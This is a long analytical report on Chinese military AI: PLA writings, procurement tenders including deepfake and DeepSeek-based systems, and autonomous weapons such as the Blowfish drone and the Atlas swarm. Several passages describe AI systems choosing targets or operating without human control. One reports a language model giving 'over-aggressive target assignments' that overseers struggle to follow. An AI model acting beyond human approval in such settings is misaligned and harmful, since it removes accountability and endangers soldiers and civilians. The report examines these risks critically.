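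The study is dated. The articles it covers had all appeared by the end of 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so their complaints about AI's poor reasoning describe far weaker systems than today's. Better software does much less to make up for the lack of combat data or the impossibility of testing for every situation. Most of the writers also believed that the United States was ahead in military AI. Yuan, in a May 2026 brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a group that works on nuclear and other security risks, judges that China has not yet overtaken the United States but is closing the gap rapidly.

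In a more recent RAND study, Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 journal articles, news reports and commentaries from January 2024 to July 2025. Most were about making weapons and kill chains work better. The writers still complained about scarce data, and many now worried about commanders who do not understand AI. They also discussed newer problems, such as "hallucinations", in which AI invents facts, and "information cocoons", in which a commander sees only the options that the software shows him. One article warned that AI would change the fog of war without clearing it. But Wang and colleagues found little about escalation or AI acting beyond human control.

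The two studies covered different literature, so comparing them doesn't show that the PLA stopped worrying about escalation between 2022 and 2024. Bresnick's search terms included "deterrence" and "strategic stability", which would turn up articles about the risk of war. Wang and colleagues reviewed 16 journals with titles such as *Tactical Missile Technology*. Most contributors to these journals are engineers, who have little reason to discuss how wars begin when writing about, for example, an improved guidance algorithm.

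Yuan's brief also suggests that the concern persists, at least about nuclear weapons. The Chinese analysts it cites have little trust in AI for nuclear command and emphasize human intervention. They fear errors that nobody can predict or explain, and misjudgements by leaders with too little time. But Yuan draws on civilian scholars as well as military sources, and some of the articles date from 2021 or earlier, so the brief is better evidence of Chinese expert opinion than of current thinking in the PLA.

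None of these studies can show what the PLA's policy is. A paper on drone swarms shows that somebody is working on them, not that the Central Military Commission has decided to buy them or how much autonomy it would allow them. Many people who write such papers have no access to secret programmes, and those who do cannot write about them. Authors also risk their careers if they criticize the PLA openly, which is why Bresnick treated recommendations for improvement as hidden criticism. That is sensible, but some of those recommendations may have been ordinary suggestions. Wang and colleagues often had only an abstract to read. They also could not tell whether the silence about escalation reflected a lack of interest, secrecy or a belief that the subject belongs to civilian experts.

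### A principle, or a limit that will pass?

Chinese military writers are roughly as worried about military AI as China's diplomats are, but less cautious. A few call for restrictions or caution, but most of the remedies in Bresnick's study are technical, such as more data, better networks and stricter tests. If the PLA followed this advice, its AI weapons would be more reliable and probably more numerous.

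Some writers think the danger comes mainly from the United States. In a 2024 article, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology warned that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country" to intervene abroad. They also predicted that groups of unmanned systems would increasingly become the "main actors" in warfare. Wang and colleagues do not report any suggestion in the article that China should hold back.

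The writers who want people to keep making the decisions have different reasons, and the difference will matter more as AI improves, because better software would remove only some of those reasons. An officer who wants human review because the software confuses ferries with warships will have no objection to dropping it once the software can tell them apart, but an officer who thinks only a person can be responsible for killing will still want review however accurate the software becomes.

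Much of the argument in the PLA Daily is technical. Takagi describes some writers who say that current AI cannot fully replace people, and others who see human control as temporary and expect AI to take over in three phases. At first it advises commanders, for instance by finding similar battles in history. Later it writes entire operational plans. Finally it takes part in everything from planning to combat, and will "dominate battlefield decisionmaking". These writers point to AI's high scores in American law and biology exams, and expect it to outperform most commanders.

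Other writers come closer to arguing from principle. Some argue that people must stay "in the loop", taking part in each decision, because AI has no morality or empathy and does not understand the laws of war. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College stresses that an AI model cannot take responsibility for its actions, so the PLA needs clear rules about who is accountable. Liu's reason would hold however much the technology improved, but, like the clause on responsibility in China's 2021 position paper, it would still allow software to choose the targets.

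Some statements that sound like principles apply only for a limited time. One argument in the PLA Daily is that people will remain the "supreme rulers of the battlefield" only until the technological singularity, the point at which AI overtakes human intelligence. In 2023 that may have seemed close to "always", but it is a much weaker guarantee if AI keeps improving as fast as it has since.

Takagi does not count how many writers hold each view, so it is unclear which is more common. Agreement on human control is probably strongest on nuclear weapons, where Xi's statement with Biden supports the analysts' view. Even there, most of the reasons for it that Yuan reports are technical, such as unexplained errors and compromised data.

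The Party's control of the army, which Chinese doctrine treats as absolute, is the principle most likely to last. Mayer thinks AI could strengthen it by letting senior leaders follow operations in detail. But senior leaders can exercise this control without requiring anyone near the weapon to review a target.

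## Who supplies the military's AI, and what do they gain?

Purchasing records are better evidence than journal articles of what the PLA is doing with AI, because buying AI takes far more money than writing about it. The records show that the PLA buys AI from hundreds of suppliers, mostly through small contracts. State arms groups earn most of the money, but many of the other suppliers are young private firms or civilian universities. For most of these firms and universities, the gains from military work look larger than the risks.

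The two main kinds of record are *tenders* and *award notices*. In a tender, a PLA unit describes something it wants and invites organisations to bid for it. An award notice names the winner and usually the price. The PLA publishes large numbers of both, partly to attract firms that have never worked for it.

### Three studies of the records

Most counts of the Chinese military's AI contracts come from researchers at Georgetown University's CSET. In *Harnessed Lightning*, Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021) examined 18,354 public equipment contracts from April to November 2020 and found that 343 of them, or 1.9%, involved AI or autonomy. About 35% of the 343 were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft, and 18% were for intelligence and surveillance. Maintenance and logistics made up 11%, information and electronic warfare 8%, and simulation and training 6%. Command systems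 and automatic target recognition accounted for only 4% each, and the rest did not clearly fit any category.

The small share for command systems is surprising, because the PLA's theorists write more about AI for decisions than about AI in weapons. Fedasiuk and colleagues suspect that the most important command projects are secret. Another possible reason is that the theorists wanted something nobody could yet supply in 2020.

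McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, collected 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. They looked most closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were private firms, meaning here companies that declare no state ownership. Private firms won 764 contracts, compared with 423 for universities and other research institutions. But state-owned companies received more money, about $243 million, compared with $101 million for private firms and $43 million for research institutions. The average contract was worth about $750,000 for a state-owned company and $170,000 for a private firm.

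The third study, *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), covers more than 9,000 tenders from the same two years. It does not count them by use, because some tenders were too vague and others covered several tasks.

| Study | Records | Period | Shares by use | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk and colleagues | 343 AI contracts | April–November 2020 | Vehicles 35%, intelligence 18%, command 4%, target recognition 4% | Of 273 suppliers: private firms 61%, state groups' subsidiaries 25%, universities 9% |
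| McFaul and colleagues | 2,857 award notices | 2023–2024 | Not given | Of 338 repeat winners: private firms 72%, research institutions 16%, state-owned companies 12% |
| Probasco and colleagues | Over 9,000 tenders | 2023–2024 | Not given | Not covered |

The only figures that break down the PLA's AI contracts by use are six years old, and none of the studies gives a share for cognitive operations, the PLA's term for influencing what people think. The private share of suppliers rose from 61% to 72%, but the later figure leaves out suppliers that won only one contract and counts a firm as private unless it declares state ownership. The rise therefore does not show that private firms are taking over.

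McFaul and colleagues counted 1,039 AI-related awards from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. That is a rise of about a fifth, though they give it as 16%, apparently by mistake. The notices that included a price came to $535.5 million over two years, which is small for a military that spends several hundred billion dollars a year.

Fedasiuk and colleagues estimated that the PLA spends at least $1.6 billion a year on AI equipment. They multiplied an equipment budget of about $86 billion by 1.9%, AI's share of public contracts. But that budget also pays for warships and missiles, while the average AI contract was worth $240,000, so AI's share of the money could be much smaller than its share of the contracts. Secret projects could also make it larger, so the estimate is more of a guess than a minimum.

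### What the PLA asks for

Many of the tenders Probasco and colleagues describe are for finding and tracking things, especially ships and submarines. This would make sense for a military that might have to fight the American navy near Taiwan. One tender was for software that recognizes camouflaged people, and others were for help telling a missile's target from the clutter around it. Another was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

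PLA units also sought AI for cognitive operations. One wanted a system for making *deepfakes*, realistic but false video and audio of real people, with a library of source material in at least ten languages. Another asked for portable deepfake equipment to use in Tibet, so the PLA also has domestic audiences in mind. A third wanted a language model to search the internet for information about people it might try to influence.

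Almost all of this falls outside China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons. The tenders for decision-support systems also rarely specify how much a person would decide. A system that recommends a target can have the same specification as one that in effect chooses it, and the difference may depend on how an officer uses the system.

### How a contract reaches a civilian firm

Military-civil fusion can sound like a system in which the Party orders companies to serve the army. The records look more like ordinary government purchasing:

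1. A PLA unit announces what it intends to buy.
2. It publishes a tender with technical requirements and a deadline. Many tenders accept only firms that have operated for at least three years.
3. Firms submit bids. For secret work, they must first qualify to handle classified projects.
4. The unit chooses a winner and publishes an award notice, which names up to three of the bidders. Sometimes it skips the competition and goes straight to one supplier.
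5. The winner delivers the product, often within three to six months. If the work goes well, the PLA may invite the firm to bid for contracts that it does not advertise.

iFlytek Digital, which specializes in speech and language software, was the most successful private firm in the 2023–2024 awards, with 20 contracts. One was for translating speech and another for a system to support decisions.

A firm can also sell to the PLA indirectly, for example by supplying sensors to a defence contractor. China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, a state-owned maker of missiles and spacecraft, placed 82 of the 343 AI contracts from 2020, more than any branch of the PLA.

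Despite China's reputation for favouring state companies, private firms won 61% of the contracts they bid for in 2023 and 2024, close to the 63% rate for state-owned companies. Both rates are probably too high, because the contract notices name only the three most competitive bidders. They are also a poor guide to major weapons, which the PLA still buys mostly from state groups.

The distinction between private and state-owned companies is often unclear. An aircraft designer from a state arms group founded Sichuan Tengden, a private drone maker, in 2016. Two regional governments invested in it, and it later sold a medium-sized combat drone to the PLA's Rocket Force. McFaul and colleagues consider the company a model of what Beijing wants from military-civil fusion, but they say they cannot tell whether the policy caused so many new firms to enter the market.

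### What suppliers gain, and what they risk

Nearly 3,800 organisations bid for AI contracts in 2023 and 2024, and 1,560 won at least one. An average private contract would pay a few engineers for a year or two, so a supplier's first contract is probably worth more for the access it gives than for the money. McFaul and colleagues write that unadvertised contracts can follow, and that these can be more profitable than civilian sales because there is less competition. Registered suppliers can also receive subsidies and improve their reputation. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* also reports tax incentives for civilian firms that adapt their products for military use.

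People in state companies and universities may be rewarded with promotion. Xi has told everyone to speed up, so managers who win AI contracts can show that they are following orders. The president of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which won 15 of the contracts, praised its work on military-civil fusion in a 2022 speech. A university president would be unlikely to do that if such work hurt careers. But this is only a reasonable guess, because none of the CSET studies follows anyone's career.

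Suppliers might also gain access to data. For example, a company that builds target-recognition software for the PLA might see radar or drone images that it could not buy elsewhere. The studies do not document any such case, and secrecy rules would limit what the company could do with the images afterwards.

The main risk is American sanctions. The US Commerce Department's Entity List restricts the sale of American technology to the organisations on it. In 2020 only 22 of the PLA's 273 known AI suppliers were on this list or either of two similar ones, and McFaul and colleagues found that most suppliers were still not under sanctions in 2025. The United States put iFlytek on the Entity List in 2019, and two years later the company reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital to a group whose ultimate beneficiaries were its own executives.

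Organisations with foreign customers or partners have more to lose. JOUAV, a drone maker that won 12 contracts, says it has sold to clients in 40 countries. In September 2024 a US congressional committee published a report criticizing the defence ties of Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua. The University of Michigan then ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong, and the University of California, Berkeley, ended one with Tsinghua. Tsinghua is also home to one of the research centres that promote dialogue with the United States on AI. The university won seven contracts, including one for software that generates virtual targets for drones.

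Most private suppliers are much smaller and younger than this. In the 2020 records, most had fewer than 50 employees. They have no foreign sales or investors, so US sanctions can do them little harm. Sanctions may therefore discourage internationally known firms from military work and leave it to companies little known outside China.

Some firms seem to avoid defence work. Zhejiang province is one of China's main AI centres and home to Alibaba, DeepSeek and the robot maker Unitree, but only five of the 331 repeat winners that McFaul and colleagues could locate have their headquarters there. This may be because companies there have plenty of civilian customers, or because the province has fewer arms factories than Beijing or Sichuan.

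The PLA can obtain a firm's products even if the firm avoids defence work and never bids for a contract. In 2022 Unitree and other robot makers promised in an open letter not to arm their machines. Reuters reported in October 2025 that Chinese state media had published pictures of armed Unitree robot dogs in military drills. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) mentions PLA tenders for Unitree's dogs and for drones from DJI, the largest maker of civilian drones.

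### Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen

Developers have even less control over AI models they release openly, because anyone can download one, adapt it and run it on their own computers. In June 2024 six Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, published a paper on a chatbot called ChatBIT. They had built it on an early version of Llama, a model from the American company Meta, and trained it further on military dialogues to help with intelligence and operational decisions. Meta's terms forbade military use but could not prevent it. The paper did not show that any military unit was using the chatbot.

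Chinese models soon became a more obvious choice. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released a powerful model called R1 in January 2025 under a licence that allows almost any use. Its earlier licence had ruled out military use. By October, Reuters had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek's models and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen models. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (2025) counts dozens of procurement documents in six months. The PLA's purchasing website carries about 25,000 notices a day, so dozens are a tiny fraction of the total.

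The tenders covered very different uses. One from August 2025, which McFaul and Bresnick quote, was for a DeepSeek model to translate documents, extract information, answer questions and analyse flight paths. Another was for DeepSeek in a command system for a cluster of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui wanted it in a training range for cyber attacks, and another tender was for "psychological attack" and propaganda. A bad translation by an office assistant is a nuisance, but a control system for armed drones could kill people if it misinterprets an order, so the number of DeepSeek tenders is a poor measure of the danger.

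McFaul and Bresnick's records run into 2026, but the DeepSeek tenders they give dates for are from 2025. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips to use with DeepSeek and Qwen models in research on electromagnetic and infrared signals. The United States does not allow companies to export these chips to China. Nvidia told Reuters that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military. Many PLA tenders do require Chinese hardware, but the records do not show how many American chips the PLA has.

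DeepSeek may gain little from these contracts. Other companies usually adapt its models and sell the result, and according to Jamestown, most of the firms that won contracts were private. One of the biggest contracts went to 100 Trust, a private company in Shanxi that sells AI hardware based on Huawei's chips and is allowed to do classified work. An unnamed US State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek has "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence services. DeepSeek did not reply to Reuters. A tender that names its model doesn't show whether the company helped, because the PLA can download the model without its help.

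Product announcements and research papers describe more advanced uses of AI than the tenders do, but they also serve as advertising. In February 2025 Norinco, a state arms group, presented the P60, a military vehicle that it said could use DeepSeek to drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour on combat-support missions. Landship, which fits AI systems to Norinco's vehicles, said its technology could quickly identify targets in satellite images and coordinate with radars and aircraft. Beihang University applied for a patent on using DeepSeek to help drone swarms decide how to deal with small, slow aircraft. Reuters could not establish whether all such products existed.

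Researchers at Xi'an Technological University made the most impressive claim, saying that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds and that human planners would need 48 hours. That is about five milliseconds per scenario for the system and 17 seconds for the planners. Nobody can plan a battle in 17 seconds, so "assessing" a scenario must mean something much simpler, such as giving it a score. Conventional simulation software may well have done most of the assessing.

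PLA researchers have doubts about these models. According to Jamestown, experts at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy judged R1 too large for small drones and preferred V3, another DeepSeek model, which they described as more compact, although the full versions of the two models are the same size. But the experts found that V3 sometimes gave unstable or risky tactical advice, including "over-aggressive target assignments". Other defence institutes complained that the tests used samples too small to prove much. Some researchers also feared that people would struggle to oversee a model whose reasoning they could not follow.

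This is more worrying than the claim from Xi'an, because people working for the PLA reported it and it concerns a model assigning targets badly. DeepSeek has since released better models, so this fault may be gone. There is no public evidence that any PLA unit has used an openly released model to choose targets in a real operation. Jamestown reports some trials, but China has not fought a war in which outsiders could have seen the results.

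### What the records leave out

About a quarter of the 66,207 procurement notices behind the 2021 study were confidential or secret, so the researchers could not read their details. The military probably publishes no notice for some purchases. Probasco and colleagues found no tenders for major weapons. The programmes that matter most for human control, such as the software inside a new missile, are the least likely to be public. A study of public tenders could therefore miss a breach of China's promises.

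A tender or award notice also does not show that anyone delivered a working product. In November 2024, the PLA requested robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives, but Reuters could not determine whether anyone had supplied them. Probasco and colleagues think many of the small tenders are experiments from which the PLA expects little.

Some of the "AI" is also rather ordinary. One contract in the 2021 study was for a $1,300 alarm. In another case, a PLA university hired an electronics wholesaler to supply an AI system for sorting online public opinion. The related products on the wholesaler's website were boxes, made by another company, that record which sites people visit. Fedasiuk and colleagues used a broad definition of AI because the PLA and its suppliers call many different things "intelligent". Any firm that wants a share of the money has a reason to describe its products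 that way.

There are signs of waste too. Probasco and colleagues noticed that different PLA units had published strikingly similar tenders for systems to guard their bases, which suggests they were paying separately for much the same thing. Corruption may be a bigger problem. In June 2024 the Party expelled Li Shangfu, a former defence minister who had earlier run the PLA's equipment department, for taking and giving bribes. The accusations concerned military equipment in general, not AI. But if officials choose AI suppliers in return for bribes, much of the AI the PLA buys might not work.

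Outsiders also cannot easily check the newest evidence. CSET put the contract data for its 2021 study online, but it withheld the references for its 2026 study because the tenders had disappeared from the internet and their contents were sensitive. Readers therefore have to trust the translations, which a language model produced and CSET's researchers checked against the Chinese where they used them. The researchers also use the records to argue for tighter American export controls. That doesn't make them wrong, but it gives them more reason to mention requests for deepfakes than requests for weather forecasts, though they mention both.

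### Self-restraint and data

China's 2021 call for self-restraint in military AI research did not prohibit any specific research, so none of these contracts violates it. But the market discourages restraint, because suppliers earn money by delivering AI and a firm that refuses a contract on ethical grounds can expect one of its many competitors to take it. The officers who write the tenders are also under orders to move quickly. American arms companies face much the same incentives.

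The short deadlines are relevant to another clause, which warned against using risky technologies prematurely. Three months is very little time to build and thoroughly test a system for controlling drones. But an army can use a quick prototype to find out what doesn't work before it buys thousands, and the PLA does pay for some research on reliability. Beijing Jiaotong University, for instance, won a contract to build software for analysing uncertainty in AI systems that learn by trial and error, and for checking how they behave. Whether the PLA is using AI prematurely depends on what it does between receiving a prototype and giving it to troops, and the records don't cover that period.

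China's request to restrict "the military use of AI data" is the one that conflicts most with the evidence. Probasco and colleagues describe tenders for collecting news, social media posts and business data on a large scale. One was for a system that could store at least five million faces. Another was for analysing payments on WeChat and Alipay, both widely used apps in China, for signs of gambling. The PLA may have been checking its own soldiers, whose gambling debts would be a legitimate concern. Still, these tenders extend the military use of civilian data, and it is hard to see what else China was asking countries to restrict. But the request is vague enough that Beijing could deny any contradiction.

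The records might also help test the promise of human control. If the PLA followed China's 2022 advice to make research organisations keep AI under human control, some of its tenders should require that a person approve each attack or be able to stop the system. McFaul and colleagues used "human in the loop" as one of their search terms for finding AI contracts, but did not publish how often it appeared.

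## Which autonomous weapons has China built, shown and sold?

A Chinese company has exported an armed drone that it advertised as autonomous, and Chinese state television has shown a drone swarm carrying out what an engineer called an "autonomous strike". But there is no public evidence in any of the best-documented cases that a Chinese weapon chose and attacked a target in combat without a person's approval.

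China's proposed ban is on use, so only a weapon that soldiers actually use could clearly break it. Critics often conflate the weapons a company advertises, those it demonstrates and those an army has in service. An advertisement is mostly evidence of what a company thinks its customers want, and a demonstration shows that a weapon worked at least once, in conditions its maker chose.

### The Blowfish

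The best-known case is the Blowfish, a helicopter drone made by Ziyan, a company in Guangdong province. The A2 model is less than two metres long, weighs up to 38 kilograms at take-off and can carry guns or bombs. Ziyan flew it for seven minutes at an arms show in Malaysia in March 2019. A company representative said that its armed helicopter drones were already operating in four countries in the Middle East, Southeast Asia and Africa, according to Global Times' *Oddly shaped Chinese combat-ready helicopter drone popular in international market* (2019).

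The representative did not name the four countries. Gregory Allen wrote in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), a study for the American think tank CNAS, that Ziyan had sold the A2 to the United Arab Emirates and was negotiating with Saudi Arabia and Pakistan. Air Recognition reported from a Moscow air show, in *MAKS 2019*, that Emirati forces were deploying a military version of the newer A3. So a foreign army has probably fielded the Blowfish, though none of these reports describes it in combat.

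Allen quotes a claim on Ziyan's website that the A2 "autonomously performs more complex combat missions", including "targeted precision strikes". Defense One's *SecDef* (2019) quotes the same sentence about the A3, so it was probably stock marketing copy rather than a careful description of either model. The sentence also leaves unclear who picks the target.

Ziyan was more specific in May 2019, when it described a swarm of up to ten drones to the Chinese newspaper Global Times. Global Times' *Chinese helicopter drones capable of intelligent swarm attacks* (2019) reported that, at the push of a button, the drones take off, avoid one another and fly to their "designated target". They then attack autonomously, but only once they "receive an order to attack". By this account, a person orders the attack and the drones work out how to carry it out. They would not be autonomous weapons in the usual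 sense unless the "target" is an area in which the drones choose whom to hit.

### The American charge

In November 2019 the US defence secretary, Mark Esper, said that Chinese manufacturers were selling drones "advertised as capable of full autonomy", including lethal strikes. He did not name a drone, and FlightGlobal said it was unclear which one he meant. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, suspected he meant one made by Ziyan. Breaking Defense's *China Seeks AI Without Limits, Ethics* (2019) notes that Esper stressed the word "advertised", which suggests he was not sure the drones could do what their makers claimed.

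Allen went further in 2022, when he contrasted such sales with China's support for a ban on using autonomous weapons and added that the Chinese military owned some of the companies, which he did not name. He had been more cautious in 2019, when he thought that China's exports conflicted with its stated wish to avoid an arms race but did not show that its officials were insincere, because governments often lament arms races while taking part in them. He saw better evidence of insincerity in China's "bizarrely narrow" definition of autonomous weapons, which made a ban useless and let China avoid open hypocrisy.

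The charge is partly right, because Ziyan advertised autonomous strikes and sold abroad. But "full autonomy" is Esper's phrase, which Allen (2019) also used when he described the A2's advertising to The Verge, a technology website. The phrase does not appear in the line Allen quotes from Ziyan's website or in Global Times' account of the swarm, though Ziyan may have used it elsewhere, for example with customers at an arms show. A month before Esper spoke, according to Kania, China's delegation had told the UN General Assembly that the world needed a binding agreement "to prevent automated killing by machines".

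Doubts about whether the drones work are only partly reassuring, because, as Breaking Defense points out, an indiscriminate autonomous weapon is easier to build than one that selects its targets carefully. Software that detects a warm, roughly person-sized object is much simpler than software that can tell a soldier from a civilian. A drone that attacks without human approval also doesn't need a radio link that can survive jamming.

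China defends its arms trade in general as "prudent and responsible". Its State Council Information Office listed three principles in a 2025 white paper: military exports must help the buyer defend itself legitimately, must not undermine regional or global peace and stability, and must not interfere in the buyer's internal affairs. China also requires certificates stating who will use the weapons and for what, and forbids buyers to pass the weapons on without its consent.

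None of these rules concerns autonomy, so a company could follow all of them and still sell a weapon that picks its own targets. The Emirates was then part of the coalition fighting in Yemen, so a critic could argue that the sale undermined regional stability, but the same argument would apply to a remotely piloted drone.

The Blowfish illustrates a loophole in the ban China has proposed. A treaty that closely copied China's model, the protocol on blinding lasers, would make it illegal to sell any weapon it covered. But by Ziyan's account a person orders the attack, so the Blowfish falls outside China's five-feature definition, and Chinese companies could go on selling it even if every country accepted the ban.

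The Blowfish is also a tiny part of China's trade in armed drones. China exports larger combat drones to about 18 countries, mainly Pakistan, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and Egypt, according to the Takshashila Institution's *The Sky's the Limit* (2025). Allen wrote in 2019 that people still flew many of the then-current models mainly by remote control. These exports are therefore weak evidence about autonomy, although a software update could make the drones more autonomous.

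### Swarms on television

On 25 March 2026, Chinese state television broadcast a test of a drone swarm called Atlas. The launch truck carried the logo of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state arms group. The truck holds 48 small fixed-wing drones and releases one every three seconds, so it can launch them all in under two and a half minutes. One operator can manage up to 96 drones, or two truckloads.

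The test used three similar-looking targets on a range, one of them a command vehicle. According to CCTV's *China-Drone Swarm Operations System* (2026), Atlas surveyed the targets, identified the command vehicle and launched drones that locked on to it in mid-air and hit it. An engineer, Zhang Wei, told viewers that the swarm had "autonomously identified" the vehicle and that "we will carry out an autonomous strike" next. That same month, a defence ministry spokesman repeated that people must keep control of military AI.

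Someone may have approved the strike, though CCTV does not mention it. An operator was at the controls, and Zhang announced the attack before it happened. Presumably someone had told the swarm to look for a command vehicle. Picking one of three objects on a test range is also far easier than finding a military vehicle among lorries and buses on a busy road.

CETC's engineers told state television that "even with zero signal" the swarm's drones can complete the mission together, and that they can operate "without human controls" (Hosford, 2026, *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*). Hosford finds this somewhat credible because Chinese civilian researchers have made similar claims about swarms. The March footage can't confirm it, because the attacking drone was sending live video to the ground, so at least part of its link was working.

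If the engineers are right and the mission includes an attack, nobody could stop the Atlas swarm once an enemy had jammed it. Like a jammed loitering munition, it would then fail China's conditions for an acceptable weapon but fall outside the proposed ban, as long as it attacked only certain targets and did not keep learning. Atlas is a more serious example of this loophole than the Blowfish, because its makers present the lack of human control as an advantage. However, CCTV did not report that any PLA unit has the system, and "complete the mission" could mean finishing a search.

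The PLA's National University of Defense Technology ran the January 2026 test in which one soldier controlled more than 200 drones. Morris and colleagues report that the university's software assigns the drones to reconnaissance, diversion or strike and can change their roles in flight. According to DroneXL (2026), the developers trained the algorithm in simulators and live flights, and one of them, Xiang Xiaojia, said the drones could resist jamming. Assigning a drone to strike is different from choosing its target, and it is unclear from the reports who would choose the targets or whether the drones were armed. The test shows that the PLA itself wants large swarms, but it is not evidence of a breach or a loophole.

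Jamming has been a problem for Chinese swarms for years. The South China Morning Post's *China tests swarm of 'suicide drones' launched from a truck and helicopters* quoted a military insider who said after that earlier test that the PLA had not yet solved the problem and that its AI was "too slow to react". In June 2026, DroneXL (2026) described Chinese university research on a swarm that keeps hunting for targets when jammed. Its reporter doubted that the swarm would do as well in a real battle, with damaged sensors, but took the goal seriously.

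### Everything except the order to fire

Norinco, another state arms group, has been clearer about which tasks it leaves to people. Its Intelligent Precision Strike System sends out drones, uses their data to build a model of the battlefield, tracks targets, plans strikes and passes instructions to the weapons. Defense One's *New products show China's quest to automate battle* (2025) reported that the PLA had used the system in an exercise. In a video at Norinco's stand at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, the system did almost all of this autonomously, but people gave the commands to fire.

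In 2018 Zeng Yi, a senior executive at Norinco, predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025 and that there would be "no people fighting" on future battlefields. But the product Norinco was advertising just before 2025 still needed a person to give the command to fire.

As Norinco presents it, the system is consistent with China's promises. But the software does everything except approve the strike, and does it so quickly that the officer's approval could become a formality. It also carries out follow-up strikes, and the report doesn't make clear whether each one needs a new command. If one command covers a series of strikes, the software may choose every target after the one the officer approved.

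### The September 2025 parade

China showed a much wider range of uncrewed weapons at its military parade in Beijing on 3 September 2025, but said little about how they make decisions. CGTN's *China showcases Unmanned Combat Group in V-Day parade* (2025) reported that soldiers could operate the land vehicles remotely, and that the vehicles could also move on their own and work in groups. One tracked vehicle carries anti-tank missiles. A soldier can still control the weapons on a vehicle that drives itself, so "autonomous" may describe only the driving.

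The aircraft are closer to service, but it is not clear how close. Before the parade, the State Council Information Office said all the equipment on show was in active use. Kadidal (2025), in *China accelerates air combat modernisation*, an analysis for the defence publisher Janes, judged that two large tailless combat drones were probably prototypes in operational testing. Both statements could be true. The drones' serial numbers match those of a unit at Hotan, a test base in Xinjiang, so China may count them as active because a military unit flies them.

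According to Kadidal, that unit also appears to report directly to the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and not to a regional command. If so, the commission is directly responsible for some of China's most advanced combat drones, and Beijing would find it hard to blame a local commander for how they are used.

China also showed drones that would fly alongside crewed fighters. A pilot in one of those fighters could approve each attack, as long as the radio link held. State media said the drones coordinate with one another automatically, which is different from attacking without approval.

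The vessels are the most likely of the parade's weapons to conflict with China's promises. CGTN described the maritime group, which included uncrewed submarines and minelaying systems, as capable of "independent target identification" and group attacks. As Breaking Defense explains, a submerged vessel can receive only slow, long-wavelength radio signals, so an officer on shore could perhaps send it a short order but could not watch what it was doing.

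Janes expects large uncrewed submarines, such as the AJX002 from the parade, to watch sea lanes or threaten valuable ships. If one waiting near a shipping lane detected a warship, it could rise towards the surface to request permission to fire, which might reveal its position. Otherwise, it could follow instructions that officers gave it weeks earlier, or its software could determine whether to fire. The PLA could avoid choosing between these options by using the submarine only to lay mines at set coordinates or to collect information. CGTN did not specify which vessels identify targets or whether they can fire without approval.

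Some autonomy at sea is also fairly harmless. Xu Kewang, a PLA officer in the parade, said that new minehunting vessels could find and destroy underwater threats autonomously (Peng 2025, *China's New Sword*). These vessels keep sailors out of minefields, and a mistake would usually waste some explosives.

The parade shows that China is buying, or at least testing, machines that would be difficult to keep under human control, but it is not evidence of a breach or even of a clear loophole.

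### Exercises in 2026

Exercises are better evidence than parades of what the PLA's troops use. State television showed a navy unit starting its 2026 training in January. Several attack drones flew in very low, in repeated waves, while ships practised shooting them down. Morris and colleagues think it most important that the PLA has made drone warfare part of its annual training requirements. But the drones were simulating an enemy attack, and Morris and colleagues don't say whether people were flying them.

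In the Steppe Partner 2026 exercise with Mongolia, an armed robot dog moved alongside Chinese troops. Decode39's *Robo-Warfare with Chinese characteristics* describes "autonomous systems" at the exercise but does not identify the dog's maker or say who controlled its gun. A soldier nearby may have been operating it by remote control.

The table compares the cases. The last column concerns only what the public evidence shows.

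| Weapon | Evidence | What a person still does | Conflict with China's promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blowfish A2 and A3 | Advertised and exported | Orders the attack, according to Ziyan | Loophole |
| Atlas swarm | Demonstrated on a test range | Operates the swarm; approval of strikes unclear | Loophole, if it attacks without a signal |
| Swarm of over 200 drones | Demonstrated by a PLA university | Controls the swarm; choice of targets unclear | Neither |
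| Norinco's strike system | Advertised and used in an exercise | Gives the command to fire | Neither |
| Parade aircraft and land vehicles | Officially in service; some probably prototypes | Can operate the land vehicles remotely; firing unclear | Neither |
| Parade submarines | Officially in service | Unclear | Neither, but human control would be difficult |
| Navy attack drones and robot dog | Used in exercises | Unclear | Neither |

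The boldest claims about autonomy come from companies and engineers, who have products to promote. Where there is good evidence that troops are using a weapon, there is usually almost no evidence of how autonomous it is. No single case supports the conclusion that the PLA has fielded fully autonomous weapons, though a critic can reach it by combining claims about some weapons with evidence that troops are using others.

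### Why outsiders can rarely check

Kania wrote in 2020 that a weapon's autonomy is hard to judge from its appearance. A drone needs a camera, a computer, a radio and a warhead whether or not a person approves its attacks. The only difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that attacks on its own may be a few lines of code, which a technician could change shortly before a battle.

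Many Chinese weapons already let their operators choose how much control to keep. An early Blowfish model could fly under manual control or in an autonomous mode, according to Army Recognition. A senior designer at a state missile company, quoted by Kania, expected that commanders would be able to direct future cruise missiles in real time or fire and forget them. A photograph of such a missile on its launcher would not show which mode its crew planned to use.

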